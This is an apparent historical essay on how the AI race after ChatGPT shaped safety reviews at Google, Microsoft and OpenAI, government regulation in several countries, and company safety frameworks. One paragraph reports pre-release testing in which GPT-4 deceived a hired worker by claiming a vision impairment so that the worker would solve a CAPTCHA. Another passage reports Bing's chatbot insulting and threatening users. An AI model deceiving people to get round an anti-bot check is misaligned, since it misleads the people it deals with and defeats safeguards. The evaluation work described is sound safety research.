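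Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, describes how Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. In some of them, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100%. But at a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99%, and that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch.

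Google's safety system was not strict even before ChatGPT. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of the company's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for certain sensitive topics and the work of its cloud division. Gebru said that the people who warned of harm had never had much power, and that her team was lucky to get invited to a meeting. Much of Google's earlier caution must have come from executives who feared bad publicity, and after ChatGPT's release they also had a competitor to fear.

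### Bard and the reviewers who objected

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft unveiled its own, according to KubeDojo's *The Product Shock*, an online history of the period. It gave Bard first to selected testers. Before the wider launch, it asked employees to try it. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

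In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. She disputed this, saying that the reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

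These accounts conflict about Gennai's conduct, but they agree that the reviewers thought the product wasn't ready, that their recommendation didn't stop the launch, and that people senior to them made the decision. On the reason for the launch, Gennai told her staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had informed the review council that releasing AI was now the company's priority. "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," she recalled him saying. Google says in its defence that it restricted the launch because of these internal debates, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

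Google's chatbots offer a rough comparison of how one developer treats similar models with and without a competitor. Google had refused to release Meena and had shown LaMDA only in a limited form. Bard was based on LaMDA and met some of the same objections, yet Google launched it within four months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison is imperfect because the technology and its safeguards had improved. ChatGPT also made mistakes seem less risky, in addition to making it riskier for Google to wait. Users forgave ChatGPT's errors, and Google's leaders came to believe, according to employees, that people might also forgive Google if it called its products "experiments".

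There is strong evidence that competition weakened Google's review, but little evidence that this harmed users. The dangerous answers about flying and diving came from tests before release, and neither the New York Times nor Bloomberg reported injuries caused by the public version.

### Microsoft and Bing

Microsoft had started earlier. In the summer of 2022, after seeing OpenAI's newest model, chief executive Satya Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Ethicists and other employees had already warned that Microsoft's planned chatbot might spread disinformation through Facebook groups and weaken people's critical thinking and society's grasp of facts. In October Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it hurried towards launch. Three people involved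 said that some ethics experts working on the chatbot asked what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems and got no answer.

These decisions came before ChatGPT's success, so fear of ChatGPT cannot explain them, and OpenAI was Microsoft's partner. Microsoft's rival was Google, whose search business it hoped to cut into. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in a March 2023 email that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". He added that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that could be fixed later. He sent the email after Bing's chatbot had come out, so it is evidence of how an executive thought about the race rather than of why Microsoft chose its launch date.

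Microsoft launched a preview of the chatbot on 7 February. Within days, users who had long conversations with it were getting insults, threats and declarations of love. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. The company began to loosen the limits a few days later.

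The ethicists had warned about disinformation and the decay of critical thinking, neither of which would have shown up in ten days. A few testers might have found the first problem by talking to the chatbot for two hours. A crude fix was also easy, which Schillace could have cited in support of his email. But his argument fails for mistakes that can't be undone, and in early 2023 nobody could be sure whether the next model would make mistakes of that kind.

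Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that key people had access to the training data, and that six years of work on ethics allowed Microsoft to move quickly and thoughtfully. In mid-March the company laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, though it said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

Several other companies cut similar teams around this time. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported that Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, Twitter cut its ethical AI team that November, just after Elon Musk bought the company, and Amazon laid off a unit at its streaming service Twitch in March 2023. The race was not clearly to blame for all of these cuts, since Meta and Twitter acted before ChatGPT came out and technology companies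 were cutting hundreds of thousands of other jobs too. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft. In a leaked recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, executives told the ethics team that Nadella and his technology chief wanted OpenAI's models in products as quickly as possible.

### What OpenAI's forecasters advised about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, along with a long account of its risks. One short section of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* concerns "acceleration risk". By this OpenAI meant the danger that launching a leading model would set off a race in which safety standards fell, bad norms spread and powerful AI arrived sooner. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. (Readers quoted an early version of the text that said eight months. Training had ended in August 2022, about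 seven months before the launch.)

OpenAI then recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of AI. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3, among other things, would reduce acceleration.

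OpenAI answered the point about publicity by saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has limits, especially when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. It surely had ChatGPT in mind. It did not respond to the point about waiting a further six months, and it launched without saying whether the forecasts had delayed the release at all. Nor did it publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down a large reduction in risk or a trivial one. It called the forecasting method experimental.

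There were respectable reasons not to delay GPT-4. Google and Microsoft had already announced chatbots, so some of the acceleration had happened, and OpenAI could hardly undo it by holding GPT-4 back until September. A delay would also have lost OpenAI revenue and perhaps its lead. But if those were its reasons, OpenAI could have stated them, as it had just described the danger so clearly. It deserves some credit for publishing the advice even though it didn't follow it. A separate OpenAI analysis found that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

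The outside testing also had gaps. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to check whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers found it ineffective at this, but in one exercise the model got a worker hired online to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The testers had only early versions, which they could not fine-tune. The released model had a longer context length and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version.

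On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on a version of the model since February. People using the Bing preview had therefore been talking to an early form of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the care it had taken to prepare the model.

### The letter asking for a pause

On 29 March, eight days after Bard's launch, news organisations reported an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people soon signed it, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories described developers as being in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, overseen by outside experts, that would make systems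 safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They also wanted everyone to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if companies wouldn't agree quickly. They didn't ask anyone to stop other AI research or withdraw existing products.

The signatories asked everyone to stop together so that no firm would put itself at a disadvantage by stopping alone. But they had no way to check that anyone had stopped, and they gave up nothing by signing. Musk was reportedly hiring people at the time to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

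People objected to the letter for incompatible reasons. Gebru and several of her colleagues thought it focused on imaginary future minds while companies harmed people with the systems they already had. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, later also argued for dealing with present threats first, although she thought competition among AI companies had become a "race to the bottom". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thought six months was far too short. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what should be paused. Others feared that less careful developers, or Chinese ones, would use the time to catch up.

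No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a six-month pause might not have changed the company's plans much.

No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, so someone who watched only the releases might think the letter had worked. But training took place out of public view, and only checks inside the companies could have shown whether anyone had paused.

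### Costly signals and OpenAI's board

If promises are easy to make and outsiders can't see inside a laboratory, a careful developer needs another way to convince people that it means what it says. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) looked for one in the study of international relations in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published that October by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action after which the sender will lose political standing, reputation or money if it backs down or breaks its promise. The risk of that loss makes the signal believable, since a company that is bluffing has less reason to take it.

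They distinguish four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, so that it would be embarrassed if it didn't. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building expensive test facilities. It can commit to instalment costs, which come later, for example by agreeing to ongoing checks on its systems or chips. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it bears at first but may recover, such as the cost of making models easier to interpret.

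The paper's case study of chatbots compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Imbrie and colleagues treated the GPT-4 system card as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They wrote that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks had received the card well, but thought it had done less for OpenAI's wider reputation because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. They gave Google's Green Lane as an example of how competitors had tried to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews after ChatGPT came out. The result looked to them much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

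The 2023 paper "Decoding Intentions" judged Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI. It argued that by holding Claude back until another company had released something comparable, Anthropic gave up possible revenue and showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The paper classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost.

Their verdict on OpenAI seems fair, though Nadella had committed Microsoft to the technology months before ChatGPT. Their praise of Anthropic is harder to accept in full. Withholding Claude could send a signal only to people who knew it existed, and few outside the industry did in 2022. Anthropic's restraint also did nothing to slow the companies that were already willing to go first, and once they had, Anthropic joined them. Still, Anthropic gave up a lead in a market that turned out to be enormous, and few developers in this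 period made a comparable sacrifice.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman thought she had attacked the company's safety work while praising its biggest rival. He told colleagues in an email, which the New York Times saw, that he had reprimanded her. He wrote that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can interpret the intentions of companies and countries.

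Altman then played board members off against one another to get Toner removed, according to a New Yorker account relayed by The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Columbia Journalism Review noted reports that Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, used this attempt as evidence against him. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023.

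Some commentators went too far in concluding that a dispute over a think-tank paper led to Altman's removal as head of OpenAI. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, and in 2024 Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty, as Fortune (2024) reported. If the New Yorker's account is right, Altman's response to the paper probably mattered more to the other directors than the paper itself.

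The days after Altman's dismissal tested whether OpenAI's board could put caution ahead of the business. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they were endangering the company's future and so failing in their duties. Toner replied that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission of creating AI that benefits all of humanity. Her view had some basis in OpenAI's published rules, under which the directors owed their duty to humanity, not investors. But staff threatened to leave en masse, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Toner resigned, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, kept his seat.

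## Governments respond to ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

By the time OpenAI's staff and investors overruled its board in November 2023, several governments had spent most of the year working on their own ways to restrain AI. Nearly all of them also wanted their countries to have more of it, and ministers sometimes announced both aims in the same press release.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. It also found that ChatGPT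 gave out false information about real people, and that OpenAI did nothing to check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms. The Garante relied on the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, so it could act without waiting for rules on AI.

OpenAI cut off its Italian users and offered to cooperate. On 12 April the regulator, the Garante, published its conditions in a notice, *ChatGPT* (2023). By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, offer to correct or erase false information, and ask users their age. It had until September to add a stronger age check. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was back on 28 April.

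Economists treated Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a much smaller immediate fall of 8.7%, though people who evaded the block would have lowered the estimate. The harm to Italy was probably modest and brief, partly because people could get round the block.

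The block meets only the first of the three conditions for panic (speed, little evidence, and later reversal or regret). Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate, but the Garante had decent evidence, since anyone could see from OpenAI's website that the privacy notice and the age check were missing. The Garante also never disowned the decision. It lifted the temporary order when OpenAI met its conditions, then kept investigating and imposed a €15 million fine in November 2024. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because authority over OpenAI had by then passed to the Irish regulator. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

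Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no European authority other than Italy's Garante issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, but credits the Italian block with real changes to the product. Those changes concerned privacy, and the Garante had no power to assess a model's other dangers and didn't try. The Italian government, which had no say in the Garante's order, announced a €1 billion fund for AI in March 2024.

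### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. A model that can do both jobs, and thousands of others, is hard to classify this way. EU governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT, and their common position of December 2022 included a provisional clause on general-purpose systems. The European Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023. Cicero's *AI Act* describes this as a significant update in reaction to generative AI. Under Parliament's text, the developer of any foundation model (roughly, a large model that others can adapt to many uses) would have to test it, reduce its risks and document it before putting it on the market.

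Negotiators for Parliament and the member states were making progress on a version with stricter rules for more powerful models when Germany, France and Italy turned against it. The meeting of 10 November 2023 ended early. Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, told the IAPP that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). The three governments then circulated a paper, obtained by Table.Media (*AI Act*, 2023), asking for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish technical data sheets on their models and have some leeway on sanctions.

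Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, traced the change of position to two domestic companies, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, documented their access to ministers. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, between June and November. Mistral, founded only in April, had 22 employees, but Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, handled its lobbying. As a minister, O had called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. After a dinner with Macron, the founder of another French start-up marvelled that he could say something one week and see the state make an announcement based on it the next.

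Lobbyists' access to officials doesn't prove that they influenced them, and a campaign group has an incentive to conclude that lobbying was decisive. The French and German governments also had their own reasons for wanting domestic AI industries. Even so, this is good evidence that fear of falling behind foreign companies led governments to weaken a safety rule.

After 36 hours of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that kept two tiers. Developers of all general-purpose models must meet some transparency requirements. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can add models trained with less computation.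 The threshold was unchanged in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model above the Act's computing threshold at tens of millions of euros. Few companies were spending that much when the deal on the Act was reached. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory thought GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July Inflection-2 had officially crossed it and that estimates put Google's Gemini Ultra and a few others above it too, but it named no European models among them.

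A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above the threshold in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. France, Germany and Italy had therefore won relief for smaller developers, some of it temporary, but had failed to replace the law with voluntary codes for the strongest models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, which embarrassed the politicians who had defended the company as a European alternative to American technology.

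The law took 32 months to go from proposal to political agreement, so it can't fairly be called a panic. The three governments' reversal was hastier, since it rested on the prospects of companies with almost no record. They gave up most of their demand within a month, but this is weak evidence of regret, because negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. Meanwhile, the EU was pursuing the other half of its policy, and in January 2024 the Commission proposed opening Europe's public supercomputers to start-ups that wanted to train large models.

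### Britain turns from building models to testing them

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities, spread the use of AI through public services and make the country globally competitive, with safety "at its core". Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. The money was in addition to about £900 million for a very fast supercomputer and other computing facilities for AI research.

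The British government set up its Foundation Model Taskforce largely to catch up with the leading AI developers. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written in April about the dangers of a race to build superhuman AI, became its chair. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it recruited researchers to examine other people's models. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and was asking the leading developers for permission to test their products.

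Cost may explain some of this. At tens of millions of euros per training run, £100 million would have paid for perhaps two or three attempts at a model like GPT-4, leaving little for staff and nothing for a successor once rivals released newer models. The same sum gave Britain more money for testing AI models than any other government had.

The institute's launch coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, reached a non-binding agreement with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Companies made more specific promises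 at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The taskforce comes closer to panic than anything else governments did in this period. Ministers announced it less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, with little evidence that £100 million could buy sovereign capability, and dropped that as its main aim before the end of the year. But they never said they regretted it, and safety had been part of the plan from the first day. The resulting organisation lasted much longer than its original purpose. A new government shelved the supercomputer in August 2024, saying its predecessor had never set aside the money.

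### Washington asks its own companies and restricts China's

At the White House on 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised to have staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights from theft and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined in September. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market, so the companies didn't have to retest GPT-4 or its competitors. If a company broke its promises, the White House could only embarrass it publicly.

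President Biden's executive order of 30 October went further. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 actions it required of over 50 federal bodies. For frontier developers, the important part was a reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It did not require a company to delay a release if the test results were alarming.

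The general threshold was ten times the EU's, and the order didn't specify how to count compute towards it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted, though it probably does under the EU's rules. Few models came near 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts two public models above that threshold in April 2025, three months after President Trump revoked the order.

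The United States already had the leading AI companies, so its government tried to keep them ahead. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told agencies to ease visas for foreign AI experts and to set up a pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power. Two weeks earlier, on 17 October, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The original controls, introduced in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch, covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. The new rules dropped the data-exchange test and restricted chips based on processing power alone, or on power relative to chip size, which meant they covered Nvidia's versions for China. They also applied to exports to many more countries, to prevent resale to China. The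 government tightened the controls again in December 2024 and later loosened parts of them.

In the autumn of 2023, American companies could train any model they liked but had to report the largest ones, while Chinese companies faced binding limits on the chips they could buy. American officials defended the chip controls on military grounds, and a government worried about military uses of AI has an obvious reason to restrict an adversary before its own companies. But the two policies together did more to preserve an American lead than to make American releases safer.

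Neither measure looks much like panic. Officials spent months on the order, and the chip rules closed a gap that officials had been able to watch for a year. The American government reversed the order only after an election, under a president who had campaigned against it, so the reversal is little evidence of whether the people who wrote the order had been thinking clearly.

### China softens its draft

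*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes in a footnote that China had blocked ChatGPT before Italy did, so Chinese companies had the home market to themselves. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, partly in recorded clips that disappointed investors. Alibaba followed on 11 April, the same day that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI.

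The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were accurate and that whatever a model generated was true. When a user reported forbidden content, the provider would have had three months to retrain the model not to produce such content again. No developer could have promised to meet these requirements, since all language models make things up.

The regulator issued the final text in July jointly with other ministries, including the economic planners, and it took effect on 15 August. Providers were now to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The final text dropped the three-month deadline and the draft's own schedule of fines. It didn't cover research and products that a company didn't offer to the public in mainland China, and new passages encouraged work on domestic chips and the sharing of computing power. It kept the ban on content that threatens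 state power or "core socialist values", and the duty to undergo a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion.

In practice, companies waited for official clearance. Ernie Bot opened to the public on 31 August, more than five months after Baidu unveiled it. No Western government in this period delayed the launch of a leading developer's chatbot for that long. The assessments mainly covered what a chatbot might say, especially about politics, and barely covered whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Strict pre-release checks may therefore do little about the dangers that concerned the delegates at Bletchley.

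Companies kept entering the market despite the wait. The Chinese press called the rush of new models the "war of a hundred models". In November 2023 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, put the number at 238 and complained that building so many similar models was a waste, though Baidu stood to benefit from having fewer competitors. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. City governments, including those of Beijing and Shenzhen, subsidised computing power for these companies.

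The Chinese regulator drafted its rules quickly, knowing little about how the technology would develop, and relaxed them within three months. It had published the draft to get comments, so the change was not a sign of panic. The final rules are still in force. The regulator overreached in a draft and corrected itself before anyone had to obey, so the mistake did little harm. The EU and the United States might have settled some of their own problems sooner by doing the same.

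### What officials needed from the companies

All these governments were trying to regulate AI models that they couldn't build and often couldn't inspect. The company that trained a new model had the best information about it and employed most of the people who could interpret that information. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78% of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Some of that was lobbying, but officials also had few other people to ask about what GPT-4 could do.

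The safety institutes were meant to give governments their own expertise. The United States announced one at Bletchley, inside its standards agency, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for its first year. Besides hiring specialists, the institutes needed models to test. Sunak had said in June 2023 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early access. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the British institute test their models before release. In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after launch. Both agreements were voluntary, so an institute that embarrassed a company or asked for too much time risked losing access to later models.

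Officials also feared that strict rules would send development elsewhere, and companies encouraged this fear. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In an open letter that Cédric O helped to organise, more than 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

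The fear was partly mistaken. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, so Mistral could not have escaped it by moving to California unless it also gave up its European customers. A better argument was that compliance costs are a greater burden for a company with 22 employees than for Google. That is a reason for lighter rules on small developers, which the compute threshold roughly provides, but not for exempting the largest models. Rules on where a company may train, or on what it must report while training, are easier to escape by moving, and a country with a small market has less leverage than the EU.

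Companies could also delay a launch. Google released Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months later than in the United States and Britain, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Ministers who worried about falling behind could count the delay as a loss, but it also gave regulators more time to get answers about an unfinished chatbot.

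## What company safety rules say about rivals, 2018 to 2026

AI companies wrote their own safety rules while governments were negotiating with them. Few laws in this period could make a developer hold back a dangerous frontier model, so a developer's own rules were often the only ones that might prevent its release. Several developers also stated what they would do if a rival were less careful, and their positions changed considerably between 2018 and 2026.

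### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

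Armstrong and colleagues would call OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a rival a promise of low enmity. If the leading developer had believed the promise, it could have been more careful. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to success. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It could therefore race for years without breaking the promise, provided it stood aside at the end.

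OpenAI still cited the promise after ChatGPT came out. In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it offered the promise and a cap on what shareholders could earn as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. In April 2026 it published new principles that left out the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. In 2018, by contrast, OpenAI had been willing to help one careful project finish first.

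The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise. But a rival could hardly rely on a commitment that OpenAI had left out of its current principles. OpenAI never said that any project had met the conditions, and it never had to give anything up to keep the promise.

### How a safety framework works

The Charter contained no tests and no list of precautions. Anthropic tried to supply both in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the documents now called safety frameworks. It wrote the policy with advice from METR, then called ARC Evals. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

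A framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This version required Anthropic to run a full assessment for that ability after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

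Once a model crossed the weapons threshold, Anthropic had to have protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. It called these safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

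OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works in much the same way but has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. METR (2025) published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In the real frameworks, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough are mostly employees of the company that wants to sell it.

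At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies made no exception for what rivals might do. However, each company set its own thresholds, so one that wanted to continue could raise them without breaking its promise.

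### Competitor clauses

Anthropic initially planned to measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, as it explained in a footnote to version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). Even if a competitor already sold a model that could help someone build a weapon, an Anthropic model with the same ability would need strong safeguards. Anthropic feared that making allowances for rivals' models would lead to a "race to the bottom".

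The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency. This could arise, for example, if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as it could. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the Washington think tank IAPS, noted that the policy provided for contact with governments only in this narrow case.

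In October 2024 Anthropic reversed the footnote's reasoning. Under a new clause, also in version 2.2, it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and work hard to persuade the American government to regulate. The rival no longer had to be a rogue state, and Anthropic no longer had to consult anyone in government first. The changelog for the October 2024 version lists 11 notable changes but does not include the new clause.

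Google DeepMind added a looser statement to its safety framework in February 2025. It argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers apply them, and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say how many others would be enough, or promise to tell anyone if it decided not to adopt the protocols.

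OpenAI followed in April 2025 with the most carefully limited clause. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. And it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's clause set no such minimum for safeguards, and could apply before the rival had released anything.

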